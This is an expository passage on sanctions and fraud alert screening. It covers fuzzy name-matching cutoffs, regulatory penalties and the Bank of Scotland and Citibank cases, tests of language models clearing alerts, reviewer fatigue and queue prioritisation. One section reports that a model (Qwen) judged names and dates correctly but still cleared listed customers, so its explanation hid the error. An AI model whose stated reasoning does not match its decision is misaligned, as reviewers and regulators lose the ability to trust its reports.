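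Rafik and Rafiq are two spellings of one Arabic name. Four of the five letters match, in the same order, so J is (0.8 + 0.8 + 1) / 3, or 0.87. Because the first four letters are identical, the Jaro-Winkler score rises to 0.92. Salv's *Sample screening hit*, a software company's help page, lists a score of 0.9232 for this pair, using Jaro-Winkler together with Soundex, a code for how a word sounds. Osama and Usama also share four of five letters, but their first letters differ, so their Jaro-Winkler score stays at 0.87.

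Suppose that Rafik is on the list and the filter compares it with ten other names:

| Cutoff | Additional names that match | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Rafi | 1 |
| 0.90 | Rafiq | 2 |
| 0.85 | Rafique | 3 |
| 0.80 | Ravi, Rami, Shafik | 6 |
| 0.70 | Rahim, Rajiv, Malik, Tarik | 10 |

Rafiq and Rafique are spellings of the listed name, Rafik, while Rafi is usually a different name. But Rafi gets a higher similarity score than either spelling, so any cutoff that catches both also flags Rafi. Soundex separates them better here because it gives Rafik, Rafiq and Rafique the same code and Rafi a different one.

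A bank compares every customer with every entry on the sanctions lists, so the number of matches grows quickly. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) counted 7,103 usable entries for people on the UK and EU lists in November 2026. A bank with a million customers would compare about 7.1 billion pairs of names. If one pair in 10 million reached the cutoff by coincidence, the bank would have about 710 false matches. A lower cutoff that let through one in a million would produce about 7,100.

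*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men called Khalid Mehmood on a Pakistani list of proscribed people. They have different fathers and national ID numbers, but a rule-based matcher scored the pair at 0.98. Some systems lower the score when the birth date, country or gender differs, as OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* explains. In others, an analyst compares these details after the alert.

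Birth dates can also cause misses, because records contain errors. Half the listed customers in Huyut's test had a small discrepancy in their birth dates, such as a swapped day and month. A rule that required an exact date match missed 49% of the listed customers who had raised an alert.

### Who chooses the cutoff?

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, offers a search tool with a slider for the minimum match score. The slider starts at 100, which returns only exact matches. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend another setting because each search has "its own unique set of facts." Users must choose a setting based on their own risk assessments and compliance practices.

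Software companies are more willing to suggest a number. LexisNexis' *OFAC & Other Watch Lists Search* defaults to 84%, and Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine* reports that most customers use 80%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because each product calculates its score differently. A bank that copies another's cutoff but uses different software may flag quite different names.

A low cutoff soon becomes unmanageable for common names. In an example from MegaVectors' *Understanding Modern Sanctions Name Screening Using Fincom As A Reference Architecture*, a search for "Khaled Mashal" in OFAC's tool with the cutoff at about 72% returned more than 170 results, most of which matched only part of the name.

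### Strict liability and the size of penalties

US civil liability for sanctions violations is strict. According to OFAC's *Will I be penalized for processing an unauthorized transaction* (2011), anyone who processes an unauthorized transaction involving a listed person has violated US law. Even a bank with an excellent filter can therefore break the law by missing a single name. OFAC treats screening as a tool that firms "may choose" to use, so a bank with no listed customers may have broken no sanctions rule even if its filter is poor.

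The UK adopted strict liability for civil penalties on 15 June 2022. For earlier breaches, the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) has to show that a firm knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rules. For later breaches, what the firm knew affects only how seriously OFSI treats the case. The change doesn't apply to criminal prosecutions.

Most US sanctions programs rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which the maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Raises Sanctions Fines to Keep Up with Inflation* gives the dollar figure, which took effect in January 2025. Agencies normally raise it every year, but Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* explains that a government shutdown left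 them without the price data they needed, so the 2025 figure still applies.

The maximum UK penalty is £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater. Thomson (2026), in *New and updated enforcement framework*, announced a plan to raise this to £2 million or the full value of the breach. The change requires legislation.

Actual penalties are often lower. OFAC generally doesn't fine a firm with a rigorous compliance program if the firm's only reason to know that a party was sanctioned was a "weak" alias, one too common or vague to identify anyone reliably. Under OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance*, the response depends on the severity of the breach and the firm's conduct, including whether its controls were reasonable for its risks. Less serious cases are likely to end in a private warning or a published notice without a fine. If OFSI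 imposes a fine, it can take off up to 30% for disclosure and cooperation, 20% for settling and 20% for giving an early account of the facts.

### Two names that filters missed

On 6 February 2023, a man under UK sanctions used a British passport to open an account at Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland. The passport spelled his forename and surname slightly differently from the sanctions list and left out his middle name. The spelling differences were common ones in translations from Russian, but the filter raised no alert. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) for Bank of Scotland describes 24 payments to or from the account, worth £77,383, over the next 18 days.

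The bank's separate check for politicians and other prominent people found him the day after he opened the account, because the commercial list it used contained the passport spelling. Staff began that review on 20 February and saw that he was under sanctions, but one of them wrongly concluded that the UK had removed him from its list. Another £75,000 reached the account before the bank restricted it. OFSI fined the bank £160,000, after halving the penalty for voluntary disclosure, and criticized it for not using spellings it already held to improve its sanctions filter. Adding those spellings would have caught him without lowering the cutoff for everyone else.

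OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) for Citibank's London branch concerns 970 payments worth £19.7 million, most of them in 2022. The sanctions list named the shipping company "Sovcomflot," but the bank's records listed it as "PAO Sovcomflot," with a Russian prefix for a type of company. The filter treated the prefix as a material difference and raised no alert. This error and slow manual work led to 328 prohibited transactions, worth about £5.4 million, on accounts of companies that Sovcomflot owned or controlled.

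In such a case, the scoring method can matter more than the cutoff. A token-set score, which separates the words that two names share from those they don't, would give this pair 100. But it would also give 100 to every customer called Khalid if a list entry contained only that word.

Citibank's filter raised alerts on other companies, but staff didn't review them all in time. After Russia invaded Ukraine, there were so many possible matches that a backlog formed, and some alerts waited several weeks for a decision. The Mr. Sanctions blog post *September 2, 2026* (2026) puts the penalty before discounts at £7.89 million, which is 80% of the legal maximum for breaches of that value. Two 20% discounts, one for disclosure and cooperation and one for settling, reduced it to £4.73 million.

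OFAC has also penalized weak matching. *OFAC Lists FAQ 892*, a commentary on OFAC's search tool, notes that OFAC blamed some violations at the money transfer company MoneyGram on "fuzzy logic failures." OFAC also treated the "weak algorithms" of Payoneer, another payment firm, as an aggravating factor.

### Why a one in 27,000 chance can justify a review

Banks can use the penalty for a sanctions violation as L, the loss in the earlier review rule. If a review costs $15 and a miss leads to a $400,000 penalty, a match is worth reviewing when the chance that it is genuine exceeds 15 / 400,000, or about 1 in 27,000. For a $10 million payment, where the maximum US penalty is $20 million, the cutoff falls to about 1 in 1.3 million. The fraud team in the earlier example used a cutoff of about 1 in 45 for $500 payments.

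Even this very low tolerance for risk doesn't justify reviewing everything. At $15 per review and the Bank Policy Institute's median true-match rate of one in 2.5 million, reviewing everything a bank screens would cost $37.5 million per genuine match. For the average review to be worth its cost, genuine matches would have to be about 94 times as common among the items the filter flags as among everything screened.

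A cutoff this low is also hard to check by sampling. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 27,000 matches below the cutoff are genuine, investigators would have to review about 80,000 of them, at a cost of $1.2 million, and find no genuine ones. It is cheaper to test whether the filter still catches names from the sanctions list after they have been altered.

The calculation assumes that regulators discover and fully punish every miss, which they don't in practice. OFSI issued 12 penalties between 2017 and its 2025 consultation on reforms. If only one miss in ten led to a penalty, and good controls and disclosure halved the amount, the expected cost of a miss would be $20,000 and the review cutoff would be about 1 in 1,300. A bank that relied on this reasoning would be betting on not getting caught, which would look bad in an investigation. The penalty may also be far smaller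 than the harm from a payment that helps to fund a war.

The calculation also leaves out the cost to innocent customers. If a held payment costs a customer $100 on average, the full cost of a review is $115 and the original cutoff rises to about 1 in 3,500. A bank has little reason to count this cost if it doesn't compensate customers for delays like the one in Osterrieder's example. The burden is also uneven, because someone whose name matches one on a sanctions list may face a check on every transfer, while most customers never face any.

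Banks keep lists of customers they have already cleared so that they don't have to repeat these checks. If a government later sanctions a different person with the same name, a bank that continues to suppress the match can miss a real one. The bank therefore needs to recheck its list of cleared customers whenever the sanctions lists change.

### How well filters catch altered names

Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, created 1,200 imaginary customers from real list entries and altered most of their names. The filter used a token-set score with a cutoff of 85.

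| Customer's name | Share the filter found |
|---|---|
| Exact name or listed alias | 100% |
| Changed word order or missing part | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99% |
| Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% |

Adding a language model that represents names as numbers, with similar names close together, raised the last two figures to 96% and 74%. It helped more with Cyrillic names, for which the list often included the original script. The test used artificial spellings, so the rates at a real bank could differ. The results still show that a filter that catches nearly every name with a typing error in a bank's tests can miss three in ten people whose names it has to transliterate.

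Raising the cutoff makes misses more common. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested cutoffs from 80 to 95 on 260 organization names and 429 addresses from OFAC's lists. Conventional methods gave similar average scores to harmless near matches and real variants, so a higher cutoff removed many false matches but also sharply reduced the share of true matches found.

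Allen and Hatfield, who work at the Federal Reserve, also used large language models to score each pair. The models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best conventional method and found 11% more true matches. Most of their scores were close to 0 or 100, so moving the cutoff made little difference.

A bank would probably see smaller gains than these. The test left out people's names, and all ten countries it covered mainly use the Latin alphabet. Half of the pairs were true matches, whereas almost none are in a real bank. Another language model wrote the close variants to fit Allen and Hatfield's definitions, and the two researchers reviewed them, but some pairs could still be classified either way. For example, the test treated "Haven Banking Co." as different from "Havin Bank Limited." A bank that saw this pair in a payment would need an address or a registration number to tell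 whether the names belonged to the same company.

Language models are also slow. The larger ones took an average of 0.45 seconds per pair, so comparing 7.1 billion pairs one at a time would take about a century. Allen and Hatfield therefore used a conventional score to dismiss pairs below 45 and accept those above 98, and sent only the rest to a language model. This cut the running time by 45% with almost no change in accuracy.

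Smith and colleagues used real records that professional analysts had compared. Their rule-based matcher found 99.4% of the true matches, but about 16% of the pairs it matched were wrong. Its F1 score was 91.3%, against 99.0% for the best language model. The difference is larger than it looks, because a program that called every pair a match would score 87%. The language models' main weakness was comparing names in different scripts, which is a serious problem for lists with many Russian and Arabic names.

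### Language models that clear matches

Clearing an alert is riskier than scoring a pair, because a wrong decision may let the payment through. Huyut tested three language models that a bank can run on its own computers. Each model received the customer's details, the list entry and a written policy, which allowed it to clear a match only if the birth date clearly conflicted with every listed date or the name was really a different one. A simple rule, used for comparison, cleared a match only if the birth dates conflicted.

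| Who decided | Harmless customers sent on for further review, out of 1,653 | Listed customers cleared by mistake, out of 1,097 |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-date rule | 298 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 206 | 21 |
| Qwen | 86 | 24 |
| Gemma | 7 | 17 |

Huyut had decided in advance that a model would pass if its miss rate was at most two percentage points higher than the rule's, allowing for statistical uncertainty. All three models passed at first. Huyut then found that 21 listed customers had been given birth dates that conflicted with the list, so the rule had correctly followed the policy in clearing them. The table leaves out these customers, and without them no model passed.

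Whether Gemma's savings justify its misses depends on how rare true matches are. It avoided 291 of the 1,653 further reviews of harmless customers, which saves an average of $2.64 per harmless alert at $15 a review. It also wrongly cleared 1.5% of the listed customers, which costs about $6,200 per true match if each miss leads to a $400,000 penalty. At those prices, Gemma would save money only if fewer than about one alert in 2,300 was a true match. Huyut didn't test human analysts, so people might miss more or fewer than the models did.

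The models made different mistakes. DeepSeek mostly treated small differences in birth dates as conflicts, which the policy prohibited. Gemma often mistook a reordered or mistyped name for someone else's. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen assessed the name and date correctly but cleared the customer anyway, so a reviewer who read only its explanation might have missed the error.

Huyut proposes leaving birth dates to a rule and using the model only to judge names, though this combination is untested. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes another safeguard, used when merging duplicate entries across watchlists. One language model makes a decision, a second looks for reasons to distrust it, and if the two disagree, a person decides. That won't catch an error both models make, so people would still need to check some of the cases where they agree. Huyut recommends that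 human reviewers sample from the matches a model has cleared, since any listed person who gets through will be among them.

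## Do reviewers get worse when most alerts are false?

Checking a sample of the alerts that software has cleared is useful only if reviewers still notice a genuine case after hundreds of harmless ones. Alert fatigue is a decline in a reviewer's attention or accuracy caused by many alerts, most of them false. People also use the term for backlogs, and for a habit of closing alerts that may be reasonable given how few are genuine. A bank that confuses these problems may pay for the wrong remedy.

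### Three ways to miss a genuine alert

Reviewers with a backlog have too little time. They may be as capable as ever, but some alerts wait for weeks, as at Citibank, and others get two minutes instead of ten.

Reviewers can also become readier to call an alert harmless because nearly all alerts are. Psychologists separate this from a loss of ability with signal detection theory, which treats the evidence in each alert as a number that tends to be higher for bad alerts than for harmless ones. The distance between the two averages, d′, measures how well a reviewer can tell them apart. The criterion, c, is how far above the midpoint the evidence must be before the reviewer escalates the alert. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

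share of bad alerts escalated = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of harmless alerts escalated = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

A reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 escalates 84% of bad alerts and 16% of harmless ones. If p is the share of alerts that are bad and a miss costs K times as much as a needless escalation, the cheapest criterion is

c = ln((1 − p) / (p × K)) / d′.

When half the alerts are bad and both errors cost the same, the best criterion, c, is zero. If only 2% are bad, it rises to 1.95. A reviewer trying to make as few mistakes as possible will then miss 83% of the bad alerts, without being tired or careless. If a miss costs 49 times as much as a needless escalation, the best criterion returns to zero. The rise in c therefore harms the bank when reviewers give misses less weight than the bank does.

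A real loss of attention lowers d′. If d′ fell from 2 to 1 with c at zero, the reviewer would escalate 69% of bad alerts and 31% of harmless ones.

| Problem | Bad alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated | When it gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog | More, among unopened or rushed alerts | No change among alerts reviewed in full | When the queue grows |
| Shift towards "harmless" | More | Fewer | When bad alerts become rarer |
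| Loss of attention | More | Usually more | Late in a shift |

A bank's ordinary records can't separate these explanations, because they don't show which closed alerts were true. The bank would need to mix in alerts with known answers and record when reviewers open and close each one. It could then compare reviewers' performance on busy and quiet days, and at the start and end of a shift. To test whether reviewers become more inclined to answer "harmless" when true alerts are rare, it would change the share of true alerts while keeping the total number constant.

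Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. A doctor who overrides nine warnings in ten may have stopped reading them, or may have read all ten and found nine irrelevant to the patient. The override rate is the same either way, so someone has to check whether each override was right.

### Searching for rare targets

Much of the experimental evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Older experiments on vigilance used signals that appeared only briefly. In screening, the image stays until the viewer moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*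 points out. An alert also stays until the reviewer moves on.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) showed no reliable change. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, a common sign of publication bias. The analysis also left out more than half of the eligible comparisons because data were missing.

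The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Fraud analysts get such feedback far more often than money-laundering reviewers, so they may be more prone to the shift. In some classification experiments without feedback, people did the opposite and counted more borderline examples as bad when bad ones became rarer. A money-laundering reviewer who drifted that way would look much like one who was filing defensively.

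There is also evidence of a real loss of attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 images each. The T appeared in 10% of the images for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the images, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. Those whose minds had wandered missed more targets and raised more false alarms, as the theory predicts when d′ falls. In most analyses, the rarity of the targets explained little about the misses once mind wandering was accounted for.

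That result may overstate the role of attention. People in the rare-target group reported clearly more mind wandering only on images that contained a target. The computer placed the targets at random, so mind wandering should have been as common on the other images. Participants may have judged their attention partly by whether they had just found something. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect.

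### Security analysts

Reviewing an alert usually takes longer and requires more judgment than looking for a letter. Computer security is a closer comparison, because junior analysts in companies' security operations centers sort alerts about possible attacks and pass the worrying ones to senior colleagues.

Analysts in these centers distinguish false alarms from benign triggers. A false alarm has no real security event behind it. A benign trigger is a correct detection of something the organization has chosen to tolerate, such as outdated software. Counts of false positives often include both, but better detection wouldn't remove the benign triggers.

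*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) had 51 volunteers at a US university each judge 50 simulated alarms, such as the same user logging in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Half the alarms were false for one group, while 86% were false for the other, leaving only seven real ones.

| Result | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
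| Escalated alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| All alarms judged correctly (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall in precision from 80% to 33% comes from the lower share of real alarms, though the researchers interpret it as a loss of accuracy. A reviewer who escalates 78% of real alarms and 20% of false ones has a precision of 80% when half the alarms are real, and 39% when 14% are. The volunteers seem to have judged individual alarms about equally well in both groups.

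Participants did work more slowly when more alarms were false, which doesn't suggest they had given up. One participant in the group with more false alarms reported escalating doubtful alarms so as not to miss a threat. But with seven real alarms per person, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in detection. The session also lasted only an hour, so it is weak evidence about how someone performs after a year in the job.

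### Fraud and money-laundering analysts

There is very little direct evidence on bank reviewers, and the best study comes from online retail. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested three professional fraud analysts on real payments that a shop's model had flagged as doubtful. About 15% of these payments were fraudulent. The analysts could approve a payment, decline it or send it to a senior colleague, and they judged 500 payments with each version of the review screen.

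With only the payment details, the analysts caught 49% of the frauds and wrongly declined 19% of the genuine payments. When the screen also showed the model's score, they still caught 49% but wrongly declined 12%. The average time fell from 79 seconds to 51. These averages seem to include an assumed ten minutes for each payment sent to a senior colleague. If so, most of the time saved came from sending fewer payments to senior colleagues.

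Experienced analysts missed about half the frauds in a queue of mostly genuine payments. They might have missed as many in a queue with more fraud, because these payments were the hardest for the model to classify. An earlier study of the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), used a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent. Comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the fraud rate, because in the earlier one the analysts couldn't pass a payment to a colleague and saw different versions of the experiment.

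For money laundering, the evidence is weaker still. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move funds. Three analysts used it for a month. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, but the share that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to over 89%, so wasted alerts fell from about 82 to about 33. The analysts said summaries written by a language model made the work less tiring. But the summaries explain why a customer looks risky, which might persuade an analyst that an alert is worthwhile, and the results don't show how many genuine cases the analysts dismissed.

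In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators rated software that drafts suspicious activity reports and estimated the time saved at 61%. Their estimate doesn't cover deciding whether there is a case to report.

*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in Brazil's instant payments, assumes a median review time of six minutes because its developers found no public source for how long a review takes. It also assumes that analysts stop 85% of frauds in which a thief takes over an account but only 55% of those in which a fraudster tricks the victim. The paper warns that every result about staffing depends on these assumptions.

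### FALCON, a method that allows for tired reviewers

Systems that divide cases between a model and a person usually assume that the person's accuracy stays constant. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, propose a method called FALCON that lets it change during a session. Let n be the number of cases the person has handled so far. Accuracy starts at w₀ and rises to a peak after n₁ cases:

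accuracy = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (n / n₁)².

It then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor, w_base. The midpoint of the fall comes after n₂ cases, and k sets how steep it is:

accuracy = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k × (n − n₂))).

When one of the paper's examples is applied to a session of 100 cases, the reviewer's performance starts at 90%, approaches 100% after five cases, drops to about 85% after 38 cases and levels off near 70%. The reviewer recovers fully before the next session.

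The software uses n and the details of each case to decide whether to assign it to the model or the person. Every case the person handles raises n by one, so assigning them a case now can make them less accurate on a harder one later. The software learns by trial and error in simulated sessions, where it earns a point for each correct final answer. It also has to keep the person's share of the cases within a set range, such as 55% to 65%. If the share leaves that range, training increases the penalty until it returns.

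The researchers assumed the fatigue curve, drawing on psychological research, and did not measure it in their tests. They also simulated the reviewers with software that gave the right answer with the probability on the curve and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. The cases, none of which involved fraud, were pictures of everyday objects, photographs labeled by emotion, and microscope images of mouse bone and human colon tissue.

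Averaged over all ways of splitting the work, FALCON was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the best rival on the four sets of images. The gain depended on how much fatigue the researchers assumed, as these results for everyday objects show:

| Assumed fatigue | Best rival | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Normal | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Rapid | 67.4% | 72.4% |

FALCON's advantage is therefore small if reviewers hardly tire. Zhang and colleagues checked it against real behavior once, using a 1997 study in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON again beat its rivals, but the test used colon images and a simulated reviewer whose recall followed the same decline. A fall in recall could also come from reviewers becoming more inclined to answer "harmless". That would call for a different response from fatigue, because rest might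 restore attention but reviewers would still know that most cases are harmless.

The curve also doesn't depend on what the cases contain, so a hundred obvious false alerts tire the simulated person as much as a hundred difficult investigations. Before using FALCON, a bank would have to measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes during a shift.

### Which remedies work?

Fewer false alerts would save time and so help reduce a backlog, but it is uncertain whether reviewers would also miss fewer genuine cases. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards answering "absent" the rarer the targets were, so a queue with more genuine cases should help. However, the security experiment found no significant improvement in detection.

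How a team removes the alerts matters too. Security teams often write exceptions into their detection rules to suppress false positives, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a language model system that clears alerts before people see them missed seven attacks in a test on 1,247 alerts. The test didn't measure whether analysts do better with the alerts that remain.

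Grouping related alerts saves reviewers from reading the same customer's file several times, but there is little direct evidence that it improves their judgment. It can also lower the share of cases that are genuine. If ten launderers raise five alerts each and 950 harmless customers raise one each, 5% of the alerts are genuine but only about 1% of the grouped cases are. Rotating staff makes sense if accuracy falls during a shift, which banks would need to measure first.

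In Amarasinghe and colleagues' study, explanations listing the six features that had most influenced a score made analysts slower without improving their decisions. Randomly chosen features worked about as well. Analysts still felt certain more often with real explanations, for 27% to 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they saw only the score. They went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparison.

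Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) report in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* that well-designed confidence displays greatly reduce costly misses. However, they simulated the analysts by assigning each display a different escalation cutoff, so the benefit follows from their assumptions about how people would react.

There is better evidence for giving reviewers a fixed procedure. In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with a commercial security center to divide each review into four stages. The analyst checks whether the alert is relevant, looks for related alerts, studies the affected computer and searches for evidence of an attack. Ten working analysts each judged 80 alerts, and those who followed the procedure were 2.5 times as likely to reach an accurate verdict. But the sample was small, and a senior analyst at the center supplied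 the correct answers. If this was the same analyst who helped design the procedure, the accuracy scores may partly reflect agreement with that analyst's way of thinking.

Planted test cases have the most experimental support as a remedy for missed rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also caused more false alarms. Airports in many countries already insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff.

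Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered planted targets among ordinary images instead of showing them in bursts. In one experiment with 32 students, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at shapes that resembled the targets planted most often, but didn't examine more of each image. In another experiment, there was no benefit for a type of target that was never planted. A bank that planted only cases of split cash deposits might therefore improve its detection of those cases but not of money mules.

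The planted images made up a sixth to a quarter of everything the students saw, and planting alerts at that rate would be expensive for a bank. A second reviewer may work just as well, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

A bank that only wanted to measure its reviewers could plant far fewer cases, which would also disturb their expectations less, but the results would come slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of genuine cases caught, the bank would need about 290 planted alerts from the start of shifts and 290 from the end. If 2% of the queue were planted, collecting that many would take about 29,000 alerts.

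## What should happen when there are more alerts than investigators can review?

The cost-based cutoff works only if the bank has enough investigators. Suppose the bank in the first example can review only 1,060 of the 5,080 alerts its system raises. If investigators take the alerts as they arrive, they review about a fifth of them and find about 17 of the 80 frauds. With the higher cutoff, which raised only 1,060 alerts, they would find 60. A bank that lowers its cutoff to be careful can therefore catch far less fraud if it doesn't also hire more investigators.

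### Fitting a fixed cutoff to the staff

Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, propose judging models by this adjusted figure, which is recall multiplied by the share of alerts that staff can process. Let k be the share of payments the team can inspect, a the share that score above the cutoff, and R the recall at that cutoff. Then

share of frauds inspected = R × min(k / a, 1).

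Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources*, proved that a fixed cutoff works best when a share k of all payments (0.106% in the example) score above it. If the cutoff is higher, some investigators have nothing to do. If it is lower, the team does the same number of reviews but spends more of them on payments less likely to be fraudulent.

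This rule works with uncalibrated scores as long as they rank payments correctly. But it ignores costs, so a bank with plenty of staff could do reviews that aren't worth $10. If all payments are about the same size, the bank can calculate both the cost-based and capacity cutoffs and use the higher one.

A fixed cutoff matches the team's capacity only on average. On a busy day, the team runs out of time before the last alerts arrive, and on a quiet day it could have reviewed payments that scored just below the cutoff.

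### Working down a ranked list

A team can avoid this problem by sorting the alerts and working down the list until its time runs out. The cutoff is wherever the team stops, so nobody has to predict how many alerts will arrive or how many analysts will be off sick.

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, proved that a team should review alerts in order of expected reward, highest first, even when its capacity is uncertain. Suppose the team is sure to review the first alert and has a 50% chance of reaching the second. If reviewing the first would save $300 and reviewing the second would save $100, the expected saving is $350. Swapping them reduces it to $250.

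They also trained models to get this order right and tested them on 14 datasets, most of them about lending or marketing and three about fraud. The team's capacity varied at random, with a median of 100 cases. An ordinary model scored 0.21 for expected profit, on a scale where 1 appears to mean the best possible order. A model trained on the costs of errors scored 0.29, and one trained to rank cases by their payoff scored 0.36. Results varied widely between datasets. The ordinary model still did best on average precision, a standard measure that covers the whole list, including cases the team would not have had time to review.

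A bank should test a model at the list length its staff can handle. *DOiT* (2026), which studies money-laundering review lists of fixed length, finds that a system can be better at ranking flows of money but worse at picking accounts to review.

A ranked list works only if alerts can wait until someone sorts them. Money-laundering alerts usually can wait, although under US examiners' procedures, banks should not tailor the number of alerts solely to existing staff. An instant payment can wait only if the bank is allowed to hold it.

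### Ranking by saving per minute

Alerts also take different amounts of time to review. Suppose that a review of a fraudulent payment saves the whole amount, and that a bank has three kinds of alert:

| Payment | Chance of fraud | Expected saving | Review time | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2% | $1,000 | 30 minutes | $33 |
| $3,000 | 10% | $300 | 6 minutes | $50 |
| $200 | 40% | $80 | 5 minutes | $16 |

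The $200 payment has the highest score but saves the least per minute. If 100 alerts of each kind arrive and the team has 1,500 minutes, the order of review makes a large difference:

| Reviewed first | $50,000 alerts | $3,000 alerts | $200 alerts | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 13 | 100 | 100 | $51,000 |
| Largest saving per alert | 50 | 0 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Largest saving per minute | 30 | 100 | 0 | $60,000 |

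Ranking by saving per alert does worst here because the large payments take up all the time. Ranking by saving per minute gives the best result, apart from small losses when the last case doesn't fit into the shift. Fraiman and Fraiman's proof relies on the same idea of using capacity where it gains the most per unit, though their cases all use the same amount of capacity. Vanderschueren and colleagues leave cases of different lengths to future work.

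When the 1,500 minutes run out, the team is working on $50,000 payments, so one more minute would save another $33. This is the price of a minute, λ, and it sets the cutoff. If a review takes t minutes and saves a share r of the loss L, a payment with fraud probability p deserves review when

p × r × L > λ × t.

A team with 3,700 minutes would finish all the $50,000 and $3,000 alerts and start on the $200 ones, so the price would fall to $16 a minute. With more than 4,100 minutes, it would finish every alert, and an extra minute would be worth nothing. The bank can also use the price to decide whether to hire. If an analyst costs $1 a minute and an extra minute saves $33, the bank has far too few analysts.

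A high price on investigators' time can make review too expensive even for payments that the bank would have reviewed with enough staff. In the earlier example, a $10 review of a $500 payment was worthwhile above a fraud probability of 2.2%. If the review takes six minutes and each minute is priced at $33, it uses about $200 of investigator time, and the cutoff rises to 44%. But wrongly blocking that payment costs only $30, so above a fraud probability of about 6%, blocking it is cheaper than passing it, and review is never the cheapest choice. A shortage of investigators can therefore lead a bank to block payments automatically even when about 94% of those just above the blocking cutoff are genuine.

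Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes letting software approve or block a group of payments only if recent audits support doing so, with analysts reviewing the rest. In simulated audits on three datasets, software decided 67% to 84% of events, while analysts' total workload equaled 24% to 46% of events. The two figures for each dataset total more than 100%, presumably because analysts also audit some automated decisions. A bank that can review only one payment in 1,000 could not do nearly that much checking.

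The cμ rule from queueing theory ranks cases in a similar way, multiplying the cost of keeping a case waiting by the rate at which staff can finish such cases. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) shows that this rule can fail when several servers work at different speeds. The rule ignores the length of each queue, so a backlog can keep growing even when a different division of the work would have cleared it.

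Teams that reward analysts for the number of alerts they close encourage them to review the quickest alerts first. In the example, that would close 213 alerts, compared with 130 under the best order, but save $9,000 less. *On the SRPT Scheduling Discipline in Many-Server Queues with Impatient Customers* (2021) proves that when a large, overloaded system serves the shortest jobs first, only long jobs wait, and they eventually leave without service. In a fraud queue, the alerts that take longest to investigate would be the ones that expire.

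### Cutoffs that move during the day

A team that must decide on each payment as it arrives can't sort the day's payments first, but it can raise or lower the cutoff according to how much time and review capacity remain.

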